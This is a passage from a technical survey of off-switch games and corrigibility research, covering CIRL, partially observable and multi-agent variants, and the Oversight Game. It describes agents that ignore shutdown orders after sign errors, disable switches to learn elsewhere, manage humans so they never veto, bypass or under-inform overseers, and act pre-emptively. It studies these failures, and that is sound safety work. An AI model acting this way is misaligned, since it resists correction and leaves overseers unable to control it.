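The proof by Agrawal and colleagues has four steps:

1. Replacing U by −U exchanges the roles of acting and switching off and leaves Δ unchanged, because π(U) + π(−U) = 1. It is therefore enough to consider μ ≥ 0, where acting is at least as good as switching off.
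2. In that case Δ = −E[U / (e^(U/β) + 1)]. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(−U/2β) turns it into W(U) × e^(−U/2β), where W(x) = x / (e^(x/2β) + e^(−x/2β)).
3. Multiplying a normal density by e^(−U/2β) gives a positive constant times another normal density, with the same σ and with its mean moved down to μ − σ²/(2β). So Δ is a negative constant times the average of W under this shifted distribution.
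4. W is positive for positive x and takes the opposite value at −x. Its average therefore has the same sign as the shifted mean. Δ is positive when μ is below σ²/(2β), zero when they are equal and negative when μ is above.

The threshold shrinks to zero as σ does, so an agent that is sure of a nonzero value of U defers only to a human who is certain to judge the plan correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

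A designer might try to make an agent defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate an agent that receives a noisy observation of what its customer wants, and vary how uncertain it remains afterwards. Extra uncertainty increases the agent's incentive to wait but lowers the average payoff, which is highest when the agent's uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss grows when the agent has more plans to choose from, because it must still decide which one to propose.

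### Whose utility the agent maximises

The theorem assumes that the agent already wants what the human wants. Suppose instead that the agent gets 5 from carrying out the plan, regardless of how the plan affects the human. In the running example, a perfect human approves the plan with probability 0.6, so this agent expects 3 from waiting and 5 from acting. It therefore has no reason to ask about the human's preferences, however uncertain it is about them.

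An agent whose goal only partly depends on what people want can fail in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour and may well ask people. But it has no doubt that it should make paperclips, so it learns nothing from objections to them.

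A goal of human welfare isn't enough either, if the agent treats that goal as settled. *The Veto Variable* argues that such an agent gains from making people less likely to override it. Its goal forbids it to kill the people it serves, but not to manage them so that they never use their veto. The argument applies only if the agent also trusts its own competence to carry out the goal. But in the off-switch game, the agent can be uncertain about U for more than one reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even an agent that knows the human's utility function exactly may lack some fact that the human has, and may be about to do something the human knows is disastrous. An agent that takes this possibility seriously still has a reason to wait.

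### When the agent's model is wrong

Even an agent built to serve the human may contain a programming error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines this possibility in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows. A safe plan is worth 1 to the human and shutdown is worth 0. A risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50.

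In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the agent maximises 2 + 52θ. The risky plan then appears to be worth 2 or 54. The agent is still uncertain about θ and can learn about it from the human, but no value of θ makes shutdown look better than carrying on. It therefore attributes the shutdown order to human error and ignores it. In half of these cases θ is 1, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The human cannot make up for this, because the best possible outcome in the remaining cases is 2.

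If the agent instead has a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders, the human can recommend the safe plan and switch the agent off if it starts on the risky one. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the agent can reach the risky outcome by a route with no off switch, the faulty version takes that route and the rule no longer prevents the loss.

An agent could test its model of the human before relying on it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when the human is imperfect, a robot that infers the human's preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. This advantage shrinks if the robot wrongly models what the human cares about or how rational the human is. The paper therefore proposes that the robot obey for a fixed number of steps, check how well its model predicts the orders, and keep obeying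 permanently if the predictions are poor.

Carey gives a case where the check fails. Suppose the agent's software treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as a single action, and always performs the bad one when it chooses for itself. During the trial period, the human keeps ordering the good action. The agent predicts every order correctly, passes the check, and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will ignore shutdown orders forever.

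A shutdown button is supposed to work when other safeguards have failed, so making it depend on the reward function, the prior belief and the list of actions all being right is poor design. Carey would rather have a small, separately verified module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. The rest of the agent should have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it, even when the agent's goal is wrong. He thinks describing such a system within CIRL is quite feasible, but he doesn't construct one.

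### Learning the answer elsewhere

In the game, the human's answer is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because an agent with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the running example, waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 6 − 1.08 = 4.92. If the human's old messages reveal U exactly, then disabling the switch, reading them and acting on what they reveal is worth 6.

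Partial learning has a similar effect. In the table above, the error rate the agent tolerates falls from 44% to 12% and then to 1.2% as it becomes surer that the plan is good. With normal beliefs and β = 2, evidence that reduces σ from 4 to 1 lowers the threshold from 4 to 0.25. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection to the work of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley as the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them.

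If the agent's model is right, this may be harmless. An agent that knows exactly what the human wants will do it. In the example, the agent estimates that the human gains 1.08 when it stops asking. With a perfect human the problem disappears, because no source of information can make acting alone worth more than E[max(U, 0)].

An agent has the least incentive to defer when it has become confident of something false, which is also when people most need the off switch. A comment on the web post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that they have a bias against admitting to plain tastes. An agent that was still uncertain might have believed them.

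### Whether the agent values the information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a well-known result about information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average. If an agent learns which of several possibilities E is true and then picks the best action, it expects

Σ p(E) × (value of the best action given E),

and this is at least the value of the best action without learning. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, examines what Good's proof assumes about the agent. It must maximise expected utility, and it must be certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability.

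Some decision theories reject the first assumption. One such theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows it may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Designers may want agents like this, since many people are cautious in the same way. The second assumption is hard to meet because exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can only approximate it. A capable agent will probably also realise that its own updating may go wrong. Neth has shown elsewhere that any probability of such a failure, however small, can make it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

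These points are weaker objections to the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote it. In that game the human's decision takes effect directly, so it doesn't matter whether the agent would have interpreted it correctly. With a perfect human, waiting also does at least as well as acting for each possible value of U, not only on average, so a cautious agent can accept the argument for waiting without maximising expected utility. Neth notes that aversion to information becomes a problem when the agent hears the human's answer and then makes the final choice itself.

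His second objection applies even to an ideal reasoner. An assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But suppose there is a probability ε that her answer is misleading, because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

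40.5(1 − ε) − 0.5ε,

which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Beyond that point Rob books without asking.

Rob still satisfies all of Good's assumptions. Neth explains that deferring isn't the same as learning, since a robot that defers can't hear "no" and go ahead anyway. With ε at 2%, a refusal lowers Rob's confidence that Alice would like the hotel from 90% to about 16%. But the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss that booking is still worth about 2.8. Rob would be willing to listen to Alice, but he would book the hotel whatever she said.

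The 1.2% figure assumes that Alice is as likely to mislead Rob about something she cares about greatly as about something she hardly minds. If her mistakes instead follow the formula with β, most of them concern stays worth close to zero, and Rob keeps asking until β reaches about 6.6, where Alice gives the wrong answer nearly 8% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues also remove one source of misleading answers by proving that, in their version of the game, a human gains nothing by lying to an agent that maximises the human's utility. Neither point restores the guarantee, because for any positive ε, Neth can construct a case where Rob is confident enough to skip the question.

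Neth accepts that Rob is right to act if his initial belief is reasonable, but points out that the game was appealing because designers would not need to specify the reward function correctly. If deference depends on the agent's prior belief about human preferences, designers have to get that prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. An agent with a strange prior might carry out a plan against climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, an example Neth takes from Russell. Designers also cannot simply make the agent ignore the possibility of misleading answers, because it would then do badly at tasks that require a realistic view of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

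### The cost of asking

Asking the human takes time and attention. If this reduces utility, the agent may not defer even to a perfect human. In the running example, the agent asks as long as the loss of utility is at most 4.8. This limit falls to 1.2 when the agent is 90% sure that the plan is good, and to 0.12 when it is 99% sure. An agent that is certain about U never asks if asking causes any loss.

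Benavoli and colleagues prove this in a version where the agent learns the human's utility from data. The human first sends a message consisting of choices between pairs of options, such as risottos made with different amounts of butter. The agent estimates how much the human would like any given recipe, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then proposes a new recipe and decides whether to wait for approval. If messages are free, the results match those of the original game:

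| | Agent certain of the human's utility | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes no mistakes | Waiting ties with the best alternative | Waiting is always optimal |
| Human makes mistakes | Waiting is never optimal | Depends on the size of each |

When sending a message reduces the payoff, waiting is never optimal in the left-hand column, and in the right-hand column it is optimal only if the gain is at least as large as the loss. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise the agent for asking. Removing the penalty helps if the loss comes from the human's impatience, but not if the delay itself does damage.

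They also simulated 1,000 humans who each sent 30 noisy choices. An agent that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility, as a standard neural network would, never deferred. Agents that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they calculated it roughly, and the choice among three approximations made little difference.

Forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare can also weaken an agent's deference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person in this position, who may choose differently if asked again later. An agent that assumes every pair has a better option treats the change as a mistake, and then has less reason to trust the person's use of the switch. Developers commonly train language models on such forced choices, where the person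 comparing two answers cannot reply that neither is better.

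## Off-switch games with private information or several agents

In the basic off-switch game, the human knows what the plan is worth, so an agent that wants what the human wants never loses by asking a human who makes no mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the shared payoff and the faultless human but let the two see different things. Their game has four steps:

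1. Chance picks a state of the world. The human and the agent each make an observation, which may reveal only part of the state.
2. The agent acts, waits or switches itself off.
3. If the agent waits, the human approves the plan or presses the switch.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the plan went ahead.

The game has one round, asking the human does not reduce the payoff, and both players know the payoffs and the probabilities. The agent's policy specifies a move for each observation it might make, and the human's policy specifies an answer for each observation they might make. An optimal policy pair has the highest expected payoff of any pair. The agent defers fully if it waits for the human's answer after every observation, and Garber and colleagues study when an optimal pair has the agent defer fully.

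### The File Deletion Game

A user asks an assistant to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the user knows which. The assistant obtains a piece of code that works on just one of the two versions, and only the assistant can tell which type it is. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code pays 0, and running it pays:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
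|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

Suppose the assistant always waits. A user on version 1.0 faces 3 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −1, and refuses. A user on version 2.0 faces an average of 2 and approves. The code therefore runs only in the bottom row, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

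Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The user answers as before. The code now runs in every state except the one that pays −5, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair does as well. The assistant has nine policies, and with the best possible answers from the user they are worth:

| | Modern code: act | Modern code: wait | Modern code: switch off |
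|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy code: act | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Legacy code: wait | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Legacy code: switch off | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

The rule for human error in the basic game explains the result. An agent should wait if the plans the human blocks are bad on average and the plans the human approves are good. When the assistant has legacy code, the user blocks a plan worth 3 and approves one worth −1. The user reasons perfectly from what they know, but the assistant can predict that their answers on legacy code will always be wrong.

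### What a request tells the human

In the optimal pair, the assistant asks only about modern code, so a user who gets a request can infer that the code is modern. This makes users on either version more confident in their answer but doesn't change it. If the assistant asked only about legacy code, the inference would reverse both answers, so a user on version 1.0 would approve and a user on version 2.0 would refuse.

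Waiting therefore hands the decision to the human and also sends up to one bit of information, but it can send information only if the agent sometimes does something other than wait. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) derives the same point in a related game, where asking and overseeing both carry a penalty. If the AI always asks, a request doesn't change the human's belief. In that game, when the AI should ask and when the human should step in depend on each other, so a designer has to work out both rules together.

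Finding the best pair can be hard even for a designer who knows all the payoffs. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### Telling the human more, or the agent less

Garber and colleagues show that a better-informed user can get fewer requests, even though the assistant bypasses the user because of what the user doesn't know. In a variant of the game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely.

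| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, they refuse, because the average payoff is negative for every type of code. If it is 2, they approve. The assistant can do no better than always wait, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

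If the user sees the whole version number, they also approve on version 1.1, and the assistant's expected payoff from always waiting is 7/6. But it can now earn 8/6 by running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B. The extra digit improves the user's answers about type B code, since approval on version 1.1 gains 3 for type B but loses 2 for type A. Asking about type A code now contributes 1/6 to the expected payoff, down from 3/6, while running it without asking contributes 2/6.

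Taking information from the agent can have the same effect. An assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. It sees how many bugs there are, and the programmer knows whether they are a novice or an expert. The assistant sometimes introduces new bugs, which matters more to an expert with few bugs to fix:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

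An assistant that can distinguish all three levels waits when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many. Novices approve and experts refuse, so the assistant fixes the bugs exactly when that is worthwhile, and the expected payoff is 11/6. An assistant that cannot tell "some" from "many" waits only when there are few. If it also waited when there are some or many, experts would refuse, which avoids a loss of 1 but gives up a gain of 2. It therefore goes ahead in those cases, and the expected payoff is 10/6.

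In both examples the better-informed pair earns more. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that adding noise separately to what each player sees can never raise the best payoff the pair can achieve. Noise that mixes the two observations can raise it, because it may tell the human something about what the agent saw. Better information gives the players more choice over the set of states in which the plan goes ahead. The best set may require more waiting than before or less, so a designer cannot conclude from a higher payoff that the agent defers more.

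These reversals don't depend on a human who draws inferences from requests. Garber and colleagues also consider one who ignores the fact that the agent has asked and answers from their own observation alone. Both examples come out the same. With such a human, however, more information can lower the payoff. Suppose the human observes the row and the agent the column in this table, with all six states equally likely:

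| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

A human who sees the exact row approves only in row 1. The agent always waits, and the expected payoff is 2/6. A human who can only tell row 3 from the other two approves in rows 1 and 2, because their average payoff is 1/4. The agent then waits in column A and switches itself off in column B, for an expected payoff of 3/6. If the agent could choose what the human sees, it would have a reason to show them less, even though they both want the same thing.

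### When deference survives

Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, then the agent always waits in some optimal policy pair. Formally, the condition is that the agent's observation is redundant, meaning that it is independent of the state given what the human sees.

Suppose first that the human sees everything the agent sees, and take any optimal pair. The human can work out what the agent would do after each observation, and therefore whether the plan would go ahead. If the agent instead always waits and the human gives the corresponding answer, the payoff is unchanged, so always waiting is optimal. Now suppose the agent sees only a noisy copy of what the human sees. Letting the agent see the original cannot lower the best payoff, and by the first step always waiting achieves that payoff. An agent that always waits doesn't use its observation,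 so the same pair earns as much with the noisy copy and is optimal there too.

If the agent's observation adds nothing to the human's, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent always waits, even if the human doesn't know the full state. The basic game, where the agent observes nothing, is a special case. If instead the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent never waits.

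Garber and colleagues let each player send one free message before anybody moves. If the agent has at least as many possible messages as observations, it can report everything it sees, and always waiting is optimal again. In the File Deletion Game, one bit is enough. The assistant reports the type of code, the user approves only when it matches the version, and always waiting earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is more than 7/4. But if the user can report the version number, the assistant can also earn 2 without ever waiting. When both can report in full, the shared payoff is the same either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer the arrangement that uses the off switch.

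A channel too narrow for a full report can make deference worse than no channel at all. In the next example the human again observes the row and the agent the column, and all twelve states are equally likely:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Row 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Row 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

- Without messages, the agent always waits. The human approves only in row 4, and the expected payoff is 30/12 = 2.5.
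- With two possible messages, the agent uses them to tell the human whether it sees column 1 or column 2. In column 3 it acts without asking. The expected payoff is 39.5/12, or about 3.29.
- With three, the agent reports every column and always waits, for about 3.46.

In the second case the agent could also wait in column 3 by reusing one of the two messages, but that would make the message ambiguous and reduce the payoff to 3.25. Garber and colleagues have 1 in place of 1.5 in row 3. With their number, reusing a message does exactly as well as acting alone, so their example doesn't quite prove their claim. Using 1.5 fixes this. They also make columns 1 and 2 rarer and raise the stakes there to match, so that the share of the time the agent waits gets as close to zero as they like. In another of their examples, the agent waits less often when the human can no longer send a message, but it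 switches itself off instead of acting alone.

An optimal pair maximizes the human's payoff by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that there can still be reason to object when the agent bypasses the human, because the payoff in the model may capture only part of what the human wants. A designer who insists on waiting in the File Deletion Game gives up 3/4 in expected payoff, which may be reasonable if the −1 for running legacy code on a new system is a guess that could be badly wrong. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the result as directly relevant to overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, since such systems are likely to have more private information. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that an agent with a suitable set of weighted objectives still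 defers in an adapted version of the game.

### Several agents under one human

Deference can also fail when the human knows exactly what every plan is worth but oversees more than one agent. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two agents that can each take one of two actions or ask the human to choose. They call a game corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to ask. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Their results cover particular pairs of games. In one case, the agents don't know whether each one's best action depends on what the other does. For some beliefs, an agent in this case becomes more inclined to ask as the human becomes less rational.

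Agrawal and colleagues define a more general off-switch game with multiple agents. Each agent has its own plan, and all of them choose at the same time whether to act, wait or switch off. With two agents, the payoff is u₁ if only the first plan goes ahead, u₂ if only the second does, f(u₁, u₂) if both do and 0 if neither does. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may hold different beliefs about its value. The human knows the true values but sometimes errs. From the outcomes the agents have left open, the human picks one worth v with probability proportional to e^(v/β), where β again measures irrationality. With one agent, this is the approval formula from the basic game.

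Corrigibility now has two definitions:

- An agent is individually corrigible if, when all the other agents switch themselves off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off.
- A group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to wait, and if in every equilibrium each agent finds waiting at least as good as acting or switching off.

The second definition considers only equilibria in which no agent randomises.

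If the human never errs, the group is always corrigible. For example, if agent 2 acts, agent 1 gets f(u₁, u₂) by acting, u₂ by switching off, and the larger of the two by waiting, so waiting is never worse. Agrawal and colleagues present this for agents that are certain of the payoffs, but it holds for every possible pair of values, so it also holds on average for agents that are uncertain. The failures below therefore all require a human who makes mistakes.

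### When the payoffs add up

Suppose the plans don't affect each other, so that f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the group is then corrigible exactly when each agent is individually corrigible. Write w(x) for the average payoff when the human decides on a single plan worth x, which is x times the probability of approval. The proof compares agent 1's options for each move by agent 2:

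1. If agent 2 acts and agent 1 waits, the human chooses between u₂ and u₁ + u₂. Adding u₂ to both outcomes multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the human's answer depends only on u₁. Waiting is worth u₂ + w(u₁), acting is worth u₂ + u₁ and switching off is worth u₂.
2. If both wait, the human chooses among 0, u₁, u₂ and u₁ + u₂. The weight of the last outcome is the product of the weights of u₁ and u₂, so the human in effect makes two independent decisions, one on each plan. Waiting is worth w(u₁) + w(u₂), acting is worth u₁ + w(u₂) and switching off is worth w(u₂).
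3. If agent 2 switches off, agent 1 is in the single-agent game, and its options are worth w(u₁), u₁ and 0.

In each case agent 2's move adds the same amount to all three of agent 1's options, so it cannot change which of them is best. Waiting is therefore best for an individually corrigible agent whatever the other does. If both agents strictly prefer waiting, the only equilibrium is for both to wait. The converse holds for the same reason, since if waiting is best for an agent when the other waits, it is also best when the other is off. The proof assumes nothing about the agents' beliefs except that the averages exist, and it extends to any number of agents.

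### Two advertising campaigns

A firm may run either or both of two advertising campaigns. An agent controls each one, and a single marketing manager can stop either agent if it waits. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, with 40% for the first and 60% for the second, so

f(u₁, u₂) = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂.

Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other. Its beliefs about them are normal distributions with means 0.48 and −0.48 respectively, both with standard deviation 1. The manager's irrationality β is 1.

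By the threshold for normal beliefs, an agent on its own waits if the mean of its belief is within 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5 of zero. Both agents' means are just within this limit. If the other campaign is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting.

When both are active, Agrawal and colleagues calculate the following expected payoffs, with agent 1's first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
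|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

The firm's actual profit is the same for both agents, so the two numbers in a cell differ only because the agents disagree about the campaigns.

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Once it acts, agent 2 does better by acting too, with 0.10 instead of 0.03. Agent 1 then does better to keep acting, because going back to waiting would lower its payoff from −0.10 to −0.18. Both acting is the only equilibrium without randomising, and it gives each agent a lower expected payoff than both waiting. Each agent acts first to prevent the manager from running only the other agent's campaign.

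If the payoffs were additive, the same agents with the same beliefs would both wait. Agent 1 would expect about 0.01 from waiting while agent 2 acts, compared with 0 from acting.

### An agent's marginal contribution

When agent 2 acts, agent 1's decision reduces to a single-agent game. Agent 1 can affect only the difference that its own plan makes,

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂,

which Agrawal and colleagues call its marginal contribution. A manager whom agent 1 asks chooses between u₂ and u₂ + z. By the argument in the first step of the proof above, waiting is worth u₂ + w(z), acting is worth u₂ + z and switching off is worth u₂. Agent 1 therefore waits exactly when an agent on its own would wait with a plan worth z. With normal beliefs, the condition is that the mean of z is no further from zero than its variance divided by 2β.

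In the advertising example, agent 1's contribution is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. If its beliefs about the two campaigns are independent, the mean is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. The variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the limit is 0.16, and agent 1 acts. Agent 2 has a mean of 0.576 and a limit of 0.36, so it also acts. Pessimism about the other campaign raises the mean because running one's own campaign takes money from the other. The limit is also lower than for a campaign on its own, because the shared budget reduces what is at stake and the manager makes more mistakes when differences are small. If each agent rated the other's campaign as highly as its own, the mean of z would be zero and each would wait even if the other acted.

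The failure can also occur when the agents agree. Suppose that running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus c, so that f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂ + c and agent 1's marginal contribution is u₁ + c. Agrawal and colleagues take a mean of 0.4 for u₁ and a bonus of 0.15, with the standard deviation and β still equal to 1. On its own, agent 1 waits because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's mean contribution is 0.55, so agent 1 acts too. This example covers only agent 1's response to agent 2, but if the agents agree about everything and expect 0.4 from each campaign, the same calculation applies to agent 2, and both acting is an equilibrium.

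Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the theorem for additive payoffs is "knife-edge", meaning that even slight departures from additivity break it. This is true for agents close to the threshold, but an agent that expects 0.1 from its plan would still wait when its partner acts, unless the bonus exceeded 0.4. Agents that strictly prefer waiting when payoffs are additive will keep that preference if the departure is small enough, because their expected payoffs change continuously with it. A designer can therefore allow some interaction between plans if each agent on its own has a clear reason to wait, which the agents in the advertising example don't have.

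### Order of moves, communication and several humans

If the agents in the advertising example move in turn instead of simultaneously, the outcome depends on which moves first. Suppose agent 1 moves first, agent 2 sees its choice, and neither can change its choice later. If agent 1 waits, agent 2 prefers waiting (0.40) to acting (0.39), and agent 1 expects 0.39. If agent 1 acts, agent 2 also acts, and agent 1 expects −0.10. Agent 1 therefore waits, and so does agent 2. If agent 2 moves first, both act, as in the simultaneous game, because agent 1 would respond to waiting by acting, which would leave agent 2 with 0.03 instead of the 0.10 it expects when both act.

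Agrawal and colleagues mention sequential moves and communication as extensions that could help or harm. Agents that can talk might agree to wait, but they might also misrepresent what they believe or intend. The model holds beliefs fixed, so agent 1 doesn't learn anything from agent 2's confidence in a campaign that agent 1 expects to fail. They suggest that designers could keep the effects of different agents' plans close to additive, or reward agents for coordinating on waiting. They consider only one human, and expect greater difficulties when several people with different interests each have their own agents.

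## Deferring over many steps: two long-run models

The off-switch games described so far end after one decision. An agent that runs for months must decide repeatedly whether to defer, and each decision affects the later ones. Two recent models cover this case. One rewards the agent for avoiding unsafe actions without asking too many questions, and the other rewards it for the number of goals the human can reach.

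### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, starts with an agent that somebody has already trained and whose policy stays fixed. At each step this policy proposes an action. The agent then chooses whether to play, which means going ahead, or to ask. At the same moment the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
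|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action | Proposed action |
| Agent asks | Proposed action | The human's correction, or shutdown |

If the agent plays, a human who oversees can do nothing, so safety depends entirely on the agent choosing to ask. Overman and Bayati set the game up this way to isolate the incentive to defer. Their agent does not have to be uncertain about what the human wants, unlike the agent in the single-decision game.

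Their main theorem applies to Markov potential games. In such a game, each starting state has a function Φ of both players' policies. Whenever one player changes policy and the other doesn't, the value to the player who changed moves by exactly as much as Φ. Each player's value is therefore Φ plus a term that the player's own policy cannot affect. For example:

agent's value = Φ + 2 if the human trusts,

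human's value = Φ − 1 if the agent asks.

The agent can't control the 2 and the human can't control the 1, so each decides as if only Φ mattered.

The theorem also assumes that asking is a burden. Write U_H for the human's extra term, which in the example is −1 if the agent asks and 0 otherwise. Switching from asking to playing in any one state must never lower U_H. Under these two assumptions, if the agent makes such a switch while the human's policy stays the same, and the agent's value does not fall, then the human's value does not fall either. The proof has two steps:

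1. The agent's extra term depends only on the human's policy, which hasn't changed. The agent's value therefore changes by as much as Φ, so Φ has not fallen.
2. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in U_H. The first is not negative by step 1, and the second is not negative by the assumption about asking.

Suppose the proposed action adds 3 to Φ, and a human who oversees would shut the agent down, which adds 0. By playing instead of asking, the agent raises its own value from 0 to 3 and the human's from −1 to 3. If the human instead gained 5 from each question, perhaps because the questions teach them the job, the same switch would lower the human's value from 5 to 3, but the burden assumption excludes this case.

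The theorem holds in only one direction, because the agent may ask even when the human would prefer that it act without asking. For example, if the proposed action is worth −0.5 to the human and being consulted is worth −1, the agent still asks.

### Why the agent may still never ask

The theorem doesn't show that the agent always asks, or that it asks when an action is dangerous. It compares playing with asking for a given human policy, and if the human always trusts, asking changes nothing. In one of their experiments, Overman and Bayati give both players the same reward, with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and costs of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. When the proposed action is unsafe, a single step pays:

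| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee. But it is also a Nash equilibrium for the agent to play and the human to trust, since neither can gain by changing alone. Likewise, over any number of steps, if the agent never asks and the human never oversees, neither gains by starting alone, however dangerous the trained policy is.

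Overman and Bayati prove that the safe pair of policies with the lowest oversight cost is an equilibrium as long as both players consider only safe alternatives. Independent learning in a potential game always approaches an equilibrium, but not necessarily this one.

A badly informed human can produce the same failure. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, by Yunjin Tong, describes a warehouse robot that detects a collapsing shelf bracket. Fetching an item from that shelf at high speed is worth −840. The operator, who cannot see the bracket, thinks there is a 30% chance of this danger and a 70% chance that the retrieval is worth 430. That averages 49, so she would let it go ahead. Asking her carries a penalty of 100 and would not change the outcome, so the robot doesn't ask. This is consistent with the theorem, because asking this operator would have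 lowered the shared payoff from −840 to −940.

The failure disappears if the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has detected danger, and if she acts on that knowledge immediately. Asking is then worthwhile if the robot believes there is more than a 100/840 chance, or about 12%, that she minds the damage. If she takes a request into account only from the next round, asking in every dangerous round is still better than never asking, as long as the robot's estimate of that chance is above about 12% divided by γ.

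She can also learn from what happens. With Tong's probabilities for the possible outcomes, even the mildest result of a dangerous retrieval raises her estimate of the danger from 30% to 46%, above the 34% at which she starts overseeing, so she would intervene from the second attempt onwards. An early request that she ignores doesn't prevent the first accident either, so in this example the robot saves 100 by letting her learn from the accident.

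### Potential structure as a design requirement

A real agent and the people overseeing it may not be in a potential game. Overman and Bayati treat the condition as a specification that the designer must meet. The simplest way to meet it is to give both players the same reward. Φ is then their common value, the extra terms are zero, and the theorem is true by definition. But the designer has to specify the unsafe actions in each state, and identifying those actions is much of what people wanted oversight to do.

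They also describe a version where the human's only correction is shutdown and the two players may value the outcome differently. They present it as another potential game, but their proof assumes the potential structure instead of deriving it. For a single decision, the structure requires the two values to be equal. Let the proposed action be worth a to the agent and h to the human, and start with the agent playing and the human trusting. Now change one choice at a time:

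- The agent switches to asking, and its value changes by 0.
- The human switches to overseeing, which stops the action, and the human's value changes by −h.
- The agent switches back to playing, and its value changes by a.
- The human switches back to trusting, and the human's value changes by 0.

The players are back where they started, so the changes in Φ must add up to zero, which means a = h. The human can still suffer a separate loss from being asked, as in the two-line example.

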